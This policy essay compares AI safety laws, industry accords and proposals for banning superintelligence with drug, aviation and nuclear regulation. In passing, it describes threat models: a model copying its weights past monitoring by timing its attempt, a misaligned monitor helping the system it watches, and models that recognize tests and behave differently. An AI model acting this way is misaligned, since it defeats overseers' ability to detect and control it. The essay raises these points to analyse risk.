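At the committee's hearing on 29 April, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would assume that a certified developer had taken due care, but the victim could present evidence that it had not. This was much closer to the position in *Science*.

Successive versions of the bill collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators also deleted the presumption and gave the task of choosing assessors to a new state commission. In August 2026 they removed the commission and the state safety standards it was to develop. The trade association BSA welcomed those cuts but still considered the scheme premature.

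Newsom signed what remained of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires an existing state agency to set criteria by 2028 for recognizing "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI systems. These organizations may take payment from the companies they assess, but the payment cannot depend on the result. No developer has to hire one or pay a fine for declining. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit carried out to a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Newsom also signed AB 1405, a companion bill that creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

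The signed law gives developers no immunity, which brings it close to the position of the Consumer Attorneys of California, who had opposed the original bill because courts could already consider whether a company had followed good standards. The lack of immunity is compatible with the scientists' calls for liability, but it removes the incentive their letter relied on. Reckless companies can skip the assessment, though careful ones may still pay for one to win customers' trust or to have evidence for a future lawsuit.

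### The laws beside SB 1047

The table compares the four laws with the final text of SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | SB 813 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Safety protocol, audit reports, incidents | Safety framework, risk summaries, incidents | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, plus audit summaries | None for developers |
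| Audit | Every year | None | None | Every year from 2028 | Voluntary |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | None beyond following its own framework | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | None |
| Liability | Damages, and fines of up to 10% of compute cost, then 30% | Fines of up to $1 million | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | No new liability; an audit can be evidence in court |
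| Power to stop a deployment | Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk, which a court could enforce | None | None | None | None |

The states kept most of SB 1047's transparency rules but dropped its rules aimed directly at reducing danger. A developer that honestly publishes a poor safety plan and follows it complies with SB 53. This approach suits people who think governments need better evidence before they regulate further, but it does much less to prevent loss of control over AI.

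### Federal attempts to override state laws

Technology companies have lobbied Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, which means overriding them with a single federal standard. At a discussion reported in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute said a patchwork of state rules could disrupt innovation. Critics reply that a federal standard could replace strong protections with weak ones.

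The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is weaker for frontier models than for AI in hiring or insurance. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California, New York and Illinois laws so similar that they amount to a national standard in practice, since the largest developers operate in all three states. A company still has to report incidents to different offices by different deadlines, but it can use much the same framework in each state.

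In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of pre-emption then failed to add it to the annual defence bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so in December 2025 Trump told the Commerce Department to withhold some of its $42.5 billion in broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia sent objections to federal officials, and the effort had stalled in the courts by June 2026 (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)).

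That month Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI for three years, though they could still regulate how people use it. In return, large developers would have needed audits by a licensed auditor twice a year and faced fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The auditors would have judged whether a developer's safety framework was adequate, not just whether the developer followed it.

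This exchange was not obviously bad for someone with Bengio's or Russell's aims, because the draft was stricter than any state law it would have displaced. But states could not have passed anything like SB 1047 during the freeze, and the federal audits would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Labour unions and consumer groups opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

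### The White House accord

In September 2026, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI. An Associated Press report carried by WPXI said the accord's measures were largely voluntary and included internal and external auditors to assess safety. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

Hinton ridiculed the idea in an interview with The Guardian the following month. As Common Dreams reported, he said that oil and asbestos companies would have liked to regulate themselves too, and asked whether tobacco companies should have designed the warnings on cigarette packets.

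The comparison fits the accord well, because a company that breaks its promise owes no fine. In Illinois, by contrast, a large developer that refuses an audit in 2028 will be breaking the law. But Hinton's point about the cigarette packets also applies in part to the state laws, because each developer writes its own framework and decides how much risk is too much. The state can punish a developer for ignoring its framework, but not for setting a low standard.

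Some signers want more than the accord contains. In June, Amodei had written that it was time to go "beyond transparency", and that the government should require outside tests of frontier models and be able to block or reverse a release. These rules would be stricter than any state law in force.

### Congress after the 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. Proposals under discussion include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" that would let companies stop their own systems. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills and respond to incidents.

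The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte introduced after their June draft. Trahan is now revising it and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also extend incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. States could still pass stricter laws, which would answer the main objection to the June draft but deny companies the single national standard they want.

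Legislators have not agreed on pre-emption or on whether to create a new committee for AI. Some incoming House committee leaders oppose a new committee because it would take work away from their own.

Trump could also veto a strict bill. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Even without a veto, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Some Republicans have already backed proposals to slow AI development, but a bill that can attract enough of them may well be more like SB 53 than SB 1047.

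## Do drug, aviation and nuclear rules fit AI?

Bengio and Russell often defend their proposals by pointing to other industries whose products can kill. Bengio asked the US Senate for more scrutiny of AI than the pharmaceutical, transport and nuclear industries receive. Russell told the senators that governments had regulated nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches reasonably well. These comparisons support requiring a company to prove its product safe before selling it. They offer less guidance on how an AI company could do so, because regulators in these industries rely on measurements that nobody can yet make for alignment.

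Partly joking, Russell said food safety experts had assured him that far more regulations apply to sandwiches than to AI systems. He argued that providers of medicines, aircraft, nuclear reactors and sandwiches must all show that their products meet specified safety criteria before selling them. He added, "If that's not possible, so be it." Medicines, aircraft and reactors do face this requirement, but sandwiches don't really. An American sandwich shop needs permits and inspections, but it doesn't have to send a regulator evidence about each new sandwich. Food rules also deal mostly with familiar hazards, so their number is a poor guide to how many rules AI needs.

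Bengio quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote that a plane would not get permission to take off if experts disagreed about its safety as much as they do about AI's, and that a plane carries only 200 people, while AI could affect 8 billion. The comparison is fair about the stakes, but aircraft engineers can settle most disagreements with tests, and people lose far less by cancelling a flight than by giving up a technology that might cure diseases.

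### Drug approval

In the United States, a company first studies a new drug in the laboratory and in animals. It then sends the results, its manufacturing methods and its plans for human trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency has 30 days to review this application and can delay or stop a trial that would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk, according to *Step 3*, an FDA guide to clinical research. A drug normally goes through three phases of trials before approval.

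| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Look for benefits and more side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show a benefit and find rarer side effects | 25% to 30% |

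At these rates, only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials pass all three phases. If a drug passes, its company applies to sell it. The FDA guide calls for adequate data from two large controlled trials, though since 1997 the law has also let the agency accept one trial with confirming evidence. FDA reviewers normally aim to decide within 10 months of accepting a standard application. After approval, the agency keeps monitoring the drug's safety, and further trials may track several thousand patients.

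An AI regulator could copy the way drug trials expose people gradually. A developer might need permission to give a model to 100 testers, and again to give it to a few thousand users. The division of labour between companies and the regulator would also carry over. Drug companies design and run most of their own trials, and the FDA gives them wide latitude, but its doctors, statisticians and pharmacologists check the results. Bengio and colleagues want something close to this for safety cases. It also makes drug trials an imperfect example of not relying on companies to evaluate their own risks, which is how Hatheway (2026) uses them in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. Hatheway's stronger point is that AI has few independent people who could check the results, since nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector.

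Drug trials are harder to copy. A drug has a defined use, such as preventing strokes, so researchers can count how many patients have strokes, but a general-purpose model has no single use to test. Some frontier models also already recognize tests and might behave differently during them, which isn't a problem with drugs.

Even a perfect trial would be too small to rule out a rare catastrophe. If none of 3,000 participants has a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 1 person in 1,000. That may be enough for a medicine, because the side effect harms one patient at a time and the FDA can withdraw the drug.

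### Aircraft certification

Aviation regulators deal with much rarer events. A manufacturer lists the ways each system could fail and classifies each failure by its effects. The worse the effects, the less likely the failure must be. For a catastrophic failure, the limit is an average of one in a billion per flight hour, according to a summary of European guidance by Sassofia (2024), a training company. Regulators call a failure this rare "extremely improbable", meaning they don't expect it to happen during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type.

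The limit comes from a simple division. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the overall objective is less than one accident from system failures per 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each can have a hundredth of the total:

10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

Nobody can test this directly, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic systems, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both systems fail in the same hour is 10^-5 × 10^-5, or one in 10 billion, which is within the limit. But if 1% of failures have a cause that disables both systems at once, such as debris from an exploding engine, the chance rises to about one in 10 million, which is 100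 times the limit.

Regulators therefore use the fail-safe principle as well as arithmetic. Under this principle, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out in *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), a manufacturer assumes that any single part may fail and shows that the aircraft can still fly and land safely.

The FAA also makes exceptions where probabilities are unavailable. Its current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), exempts emergency evacuation equipment from the probability requirement because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to work out how likely each scenario is. The agency instead asks for particular design features or reliability demonstrations. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to isolate models during dangerous tests, protect the weights and show that a shutdown mechanism works. It would know less than the FAA does about whether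 its requirements were enough.

Ordinary aviation software is another useful precedent. Engineers follow stricter development procedures when an error could do more harm, generally without assigning the software a failure rate. They also trace each requirement to the code that implements it. A developer could adopt the stricter procedures for a frontier model, but nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights in a neural network.

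Developers may use one AI system to monitor another, much as aircraft have backup systems, but the two may not be independent. If both are copies of the same model, or learned from similar data, they may make the same mistake. A misaligned monitor might even help the system it is supposed to watch.

Aviation's calculations can fail too. Crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after a flight control system that relied on a single sensor pushed the planes' noses down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize the fault and respond quickly. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to demand clearer documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times, and the 2024 guidance does so. Regulators could ground the planes while Boeing fixed them, but they might not be able to stop an AI system that had copied itself elsewhere.

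### Reactor licensing

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews a reactor's design, its site and the company that will run it. The company can apply for a construction permit and later for an operating licence, or for one licence that covers both. It must show that the reactor could withstand specified accidents, such as a break in a large cooling pipe.

Engineers also use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of combinations of failures. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 10 years, its backup generators fail in 1 of every 1,000 such outages, and operators then fail to restore power in time in 1 of every 10 of those cases. The chance of reactor core damage from this sequence is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000 per year. Engineers add up many such sequences to estimate the total risk.

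The NRC set its safety goals in a 1986 policy statement. A nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to either a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident or the local risk of dying of cancer. The agency's working figures are less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation and less than one large early release of radioactivity per 100,000 years. These are goals rather than strict licence conditions.

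The operating record provides a rough check on the estimates. Reactors worldwide have operated for about 20,000 reactor-years, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year would mean about two cases of core damage. At least five power reactors have melted down, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The American goals did not apply to the last four, but the comparison suggests that the industry's risk was somewhat higher than 1 in 10,000. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut the outside power and its tsunami flooded most of the backup generators, so failures that looked independent had one cause.

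AI developers could write down accident sequences in the same way. In one such sequence, a model tries to copy its weights, the monitoring software misses the attempt, and the network barrier fails. Developers could measure how often the monitoring catches staged attempts. But multiplying the probabilities of each step would be misleading if a capable model, unlike a cooling pipe, could choose when to try, since it might wait until the monitoring was weak.

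The table compares the conditions that make these methods work.

| Condition | Drugs | Aircraft | Reactors | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined use | A disease and a dose | Flight within set limits | Producing electricity | None, and users keep finding new ones |
| Measurable endpoint | Symptoms, deaths, side effects | Failures per flight hour | Core damage per year | Available for some abilities, but not for alignment |
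| Known failure model | Partial, so trials are necessary | Good for most parts | Good for most accidents | Poor |
| Independent failures | Mostly, between patients | Mostly, by design | Often, except in disasters such as floods | Doubtful, since copies share flaws |
| Learning from small accidents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for misuse, perhaps not for loss of control |

The last condition matters most for the scientists' argument. Drug, aviation and nuclear rules all became stricter after disasters that most people survived. Russell has said the head of one AI company told him privately that a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman recounts a conversation in which Russell gave the example of a cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid or freezes a financial system for weeks. Hinton has also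 warned of an AI Chernobyl (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

Nobody can check an anonymous executive's remark, but the reasoning is plausible. It has the same weakness as punitive damages for near misses, because an irreversible disaster might come first.

### Russell's acceptable extinction risk

Russell wants governments to set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence". For human extinction, he has suggested a limit of between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion per year. In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he started from a limit of 1 in 10 million per year for a nuclear meltdown and made it 10 to 100 times stricter because extinction would be far worse.

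The risk limit Russell starts from is uncertain. In February 2026 he attributed the limit of 1 in 10 million to European rules, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). But Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* gives the accepted meltdown risk as one in a million, and the NRC's figure for core damage is 1 in 10,000. Britain's nuclear regulator does use 1 in 10 million per year as an objective, but for accidents that would kill at least 100 people, which are much rarer than meltdowns. Russell's estimates of how far AI exceeds the limit also vary, from 100,000 to 50 million times.

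The second step is more lenient toward AI than it looks. In his conversation with Gilman, Russell put Chernobyl's death toll at about 4,000. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, or 2 million times as many. If the acceptable probability fell in proportion to deaths, a limit of 1 in 10 million for an accident like Chernobyl would become 1 in 20 trillion for extinction, even without counting the people who would never be born.

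Koch mentions another basis for the 1 in 100 million figure, the risk of extinction from an asteroid. This basis has the advantage of not depending on nuclear rules. Under it, AI could at most double a danger that humanity already faces. The NRC's approach would be much stricter, since it lets a nuclear plant raise the existing risk by only a thousandth.

These disagreements make little practical difference. Nobody has a method that could show a highly capable system's risk to be below 1 in 1,000, let alone 1 in 100 million. Licensing under any of these limits, applied strictly, would therefore ban such systems until their developers could show that they met the limit. Russell seems to accept this. In September 2026 he told NDTV (*On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*) that he wanted a barrier rather than a slowdown, and that companies should pass it only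 by demonstrating that their systems had the necessary safety properties.

### Numerical limits for frontier AI

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung distinguished risk thresholds, such as a maximum yearly chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people, from capability thresholds, such as the ability to guide a beginner through making a pathogen. They recommended that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to choose capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on the capability thresholds, because risk estimates are still too unreliable.

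Suppose a government accepts a chance of 1 in 10,000 per year that somebody uses a model to carry out such an attack. If 100 people try each year, each attempt must have less than about a one-in-a-million chance of success. No laboratory study could measure a chance that small, but testers can compare how beginners perform with and without the model, and the regulator can require safeguards if the model helps the beginners. Setting the number is still useful because it requires the government to state how much risk it accepts.

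This works less well for loss of control, because it is unclear which capabilities to test and how an AI system would use them. In 2025 Tegmark and three colleagues at MIT proposed that developers estimate the probability of losing control of a highly capable system. They called this probability the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered the chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere.

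The team also studied games in which weaker AI systems supervised stronger ones. When the stronger system had a 400-point advantage on the rating scale used in chess, supervision succeeded about 52% of the time in a debate game and 9% to 14% of the time in three other games. These results suggest that researchers are far from the reliability that aviation demands, though they are not estimates of extinction risk, because the games are simple and failure in them harms nobody.

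### Did strict rules block good products?

Opponents of AI regulation draw a different lesson from the same history. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the precautionary principle had prevented the large-scale use of nuclear power, and that this was perhaps the worst mistake Western society had made in his lifetime.

There is evidence of this kind of harm. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs per year had since fallen by more than half, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. Kharecha and Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths, mainly by reducing air pollution from coal. Yet only two reactors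 that the NRC authorized after 1978 had entered commercial operation by May 2025, according to an executive order by President Trump. In the same order, he told the agency to decide on new applications within 18 months.

But not every missing drug was a loss. When the FDA reviewed medicines it had approved before 1962, it found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Reactor construction in the United States declined partly because of regulation, but also because of high interest rates, slower growth in electricity demand and poor project management. France has regulated its reactors too and gets about two thirds of its electricity from them. Aviation is a better example for Russell, since air travel grew enormously under strict certification, perhaps partly because passengers trust it.

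The possible cost of delaying AI is much larger. Russell himself told the Senate that safe general-purpose AI could be worth about $14 quadrillion. If people value benefits 5% less for each year they have to wait, a one-year delay would cost about $700 trillion, several times the world's annual output. On the same assumptions, the delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of losing the whole benefit by more than about 5 percentage points, even without counting any lives. So the critics have a strong argument against rules that delay AI without making it much safer, but a weak one if the delay would let researchers solve alignment.

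### The "FDA for AI" that Washington rejected

In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, publicly compared a planned executive order to drug approval. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, reports that the leaked draft did not resemble the FDA's system. Companies could have voluntarily given the government access to their models for 90 days before release, and the draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The National Security Agency, an intelligence service, would have carried out classified evaluations, whereas the FDA is a civilian regulator. Trump still postponed the signing because the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China.

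An order that followed in June created a voluntary 30-day review period but no power to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In July the outgoing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing (PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026)). Officials completed a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

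Gilman writes that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and its restricted version, Mythos 5, three days after their release because they could carry out cyberattacks, and lifted the restrictions a few weeks later. Officials can therefore act quickly when a danger alarms them. But a drug company knows before it applies what evidence the FDA expects, while Anthropic had no comparable public standard to meet.

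### An atomic energy agency for AI

National rules would not stop a dangerous system built abroad, so Bengio asked the Senate for a treaty and a UN agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency would standardize safety restrictions, protections against cyberattacks and rules about who may use powerful AI. Russell also considered an international body essential, but noted that supporters disagreed about whether to model it on the IAEA or on the UN agencies for aviation and shipping.

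The nuclear and aviation models differ considerably. The IAEA, founded in 1957, leaves reactor licensing to national regulators, and most of its safety standards are not binding on its members. Its strongest powers concern weapons. Under safeguards agreements, governments declare their nuclear material, and inspectors count it, seal it and watch it with cameras to check that nobody diverts it to make bombs. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for aviation and audits how well governments enforce them. Other countries can then restrict flights by airlines from states with poor oversight.

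Bengio's testimony combined both approaches. He wanted global minimum standards that national regulators would enforce, with trade barriers to pressure countries that did not comply. He linked to a more detailed plan by Robert Trager and colleagues. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) proposes an organization that would certify countries rather than companies, much as ICAO audits countries. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries and would not export advanced chips to them. These restrictions would give governments a reason to join, but only if the members included the countries that make the chips and those with the largest markets.

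An AI agency could copy some of the IAEA's methods. Inspectors could track advanced chips, much as the IAEA tracks enriched uranium, and monitor large data centres. They could confirm how many chips a company had used, but not whether somebody had copied a trained model's weights. They would also have the same trouble as a national regulator in judging whether the model was aligned.

Nuclear inspections have also failed. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while the IAEA inspected its declared sites, and the agency gained wider inspection powers in 1997. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. Safeguards have still made secret programmes harder and riskier, which may be enough when the aim is to keep the number of nuclear powers small. An AI agency would have to be more effective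 than that if a single misaligned superintelligence could cause a worldwide loss of control.

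## What does the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence ask for?

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, released a one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

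Unlike the six-month pause, the 2025 prohibition would have no time limit and would cover only systems well beyond those that existed in 2025. Read literally, it would let companies keep improving their chatbots until the next improvement would produce a superintelligence. Nobody knows which improvement that would be, so a law would have to stop developers earlier, and the statement does not specify how much earlier.

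### The signers and their reasons

The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported an early count of more than 1,000 experts and public figures. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, reported more than 15,000 signatures on 22 October and almost 65,000 by publication. Members of the public could also sign, so the total is better evidence of public interest than of scientific opinion.

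Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the call, as did Andrew Yao, another Turing Award winner, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The institute's lists of prominent signers do not include Altman, Hassabis or Amodei, who had signed the one-sentence 2023 statement about extinction, which proposed no rule. The 2025 call would forbid something that several AI companies are openly trying to build.

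Bengio said in the announcement that AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within a few years. He said such advances could help solve major global problems, but scientists must first work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misalignment or misuse. He also wanted the public to have a much stronger say. His safety standard is far stricter than the one he gave the US Senate in 2023, which was evidence that a system was "sufficiently safe". Hardly any useful tool is incapable of harming people, so a ban that lasted until AI met his new standard might never end. The statement itself requires only agreement that developers will proceed safely and keep control.

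Russell said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures for a technology whose developers see a significant chance that it will cause human extinction. This is a fair account of the first condition, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build the system, but it omits the second, under which even a company that had proved its superintelligence safe could not build it if the public objected.

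In 2023, Hinton called it naive to expect a halt. The announcement names him but does not quote him, so it does not explain why he came to support a prohibition.

The institute also published a poll of Americans in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not show that, because the 95% may include people who want fast progress with some rules or who have no opinion, so the 64% figure supports his case better.

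### A definition for something that does not exist

A law needs some quantity that regulators can measure before a superintelligence is built, because the danger the signers fear would already exist by the time regulators could test a finished one.

The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think that AI companies are not on track to solve alignment in time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, presented it at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and they also published a full draft treaty. They use training compute as the measure:

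- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.

The imaginary company's run of 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP would be 180 times the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is also over the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit so low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need, and they consider a limit that is too high much worse than one that is too low. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new general-purpose models on the scale of those trained in 2025. The treaty would therefore prohibit far more than the statement calls for.

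The draft would also restrict research, since better algorithms can make up for missing compute. It lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, together they would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so secret training would be slow. But Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After three years it would be 27 times smaller, and the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 54 days.

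Some inventions suddenly reduce the compute that AI requires. The paper includes an estimate that the transformer alone cut it by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The draft would therefore ban research that leads to more capable general AI, and inspectors would check that permitted training uses only approved methods. Self-driving cars and other specialized applications would be exempt. The paper acknowledges that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". The ban would be hard to keep narrow, because a better way to train a car's software may also improve a language model.

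Critics can reasonably object that "superintelligence" is too vague for a law. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* pointed out that computers have long beaten people at particular tasks, so regulators would have to decide when improvements across enough tasks become unacceptable. A compute limit avoids this vagueness but also bans many systems that are not superintelligent. Legislators could instead ban specific abilities, such as resisting shutdown, which would be closer to Russell's 2023 red lines. But testers would usually discover a forbidden ability only after training had produced it.

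### Who would decide that the conditions hold?

The statement does not specify who would decide whether there is scientific consensus. Governments could appoint a panel like the one behind the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, but they would still have to decide how much agreement is enough. If a panel of 100 experts needed 90 votes to end the ban, any 11 could keep it in force. If it needed only 60, the ban could end while 40 experts expected a disaster. Governments would also have to choose the members, and many of the people who know most about these systems work for AI companies and may profit if the ban ends.

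Scher and colleagues suggest more concrete conditions for ending their prohibition. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over several years and an established consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls against misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. A record of success is easier to check than a general opinion, but it would come from systems weaker than the one in question, so the panel would have to judge whether the methods carry over to the stronger system.

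These conditions may take a very long time to meet, and the paper plans for a halt lasting decades. A critic could say that scientists seldom agree on anything so contested, so the statement amounts to a permanent ban. Supporters can answer that lasting disagreement about whether a machine will kill everyone is a good reason not to build it. That answer holds as long as the disagreement reflects real uncertainty about the machine. It is weaker if a few experts would reject any evidence, or if research stops because investors no longer expect to profit from the result.

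Some researchers hope to shorten the wait by having AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, while more capable ones would be more dangerous if misaligned. People would also need good reason to trust the systems' work, or a reliable way to get useful work from systems they don't trust. These are strong reasons not to depend on the plan, but they don't show that it would fail.

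Public support is easier to measure, but the result depends on who asks and how. Opinion can change within months, and the institute polled only Americans, although a superintelligence would affect people everywhere. A vote in an elected legislature is probably the most practical test. Scher and colleagues do not include such a vote, or any other form of public consent, among their conditions for ending the ban in their proposed international treaty. They would let an executive council govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members.

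### Could a ban work across borders?

Scher and colleagues largely accept the usual objection that China would continue if the United States stopped. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. Their treaty would therefore have to cover every country with enough chips.

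Governments would search for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and inspections, and would track each new chip from the factory. At first, inspectors would need physical access to the chips to check whether companies were running old models or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of this checking. Members would refuse to export chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then take other steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. That wording could cover sabotage or even military force, so the treaty itself could start a conflict.

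The paper also argues against waiting. Once a company has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe or substantially automate AI research, governments must control how models are used as well as how they are trained, which requires more intrusive inspection. This may already be a problem. According to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026), by November 2026 Anthropic was setting a 14-day waiting period before using a new frontier model in research to improve its successors. The treaty's main limits apply to training, so they would do little about the models that companies already have.

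Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who wants a legal ban, answers the point about China by citing Ronald Reagan, who negotiated nuclear arms control with Mikhail Gorbachev. That example shows that bitter rivals can agree when both see the danger. But both governments already had nuclear weapons and knew what they could do, whereas leaders today do not agree that superintelligence is a threat. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026, "We will only encourage superintelligence." As Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* noted, he seemed unaware that the word has a technical meaning, and he had just ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". His remark is therefore better evidence of his attitude to AI in general than of a considered view on superintelligence.

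Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and measures that increase trust between governments.

### Lost benefits and the power of the enforcer

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He said more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for families. The organizers of the 2025 call reply that controllable tools built for particular problems in health, energy and education can provide most of these benefits.

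Neither side can show how much of the benefit depends on superintelligence. Castro's objection is weak against the statement taken literally, because companies could keep improving AI below that level. It is much stronger against a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which would rule out better general-purpose models that might be harmless. If LeCun is right that today's language models are a technological dead end, a ban on superintelligence alone would barely affect their developers, while a compute limit would end their business of training new ones.

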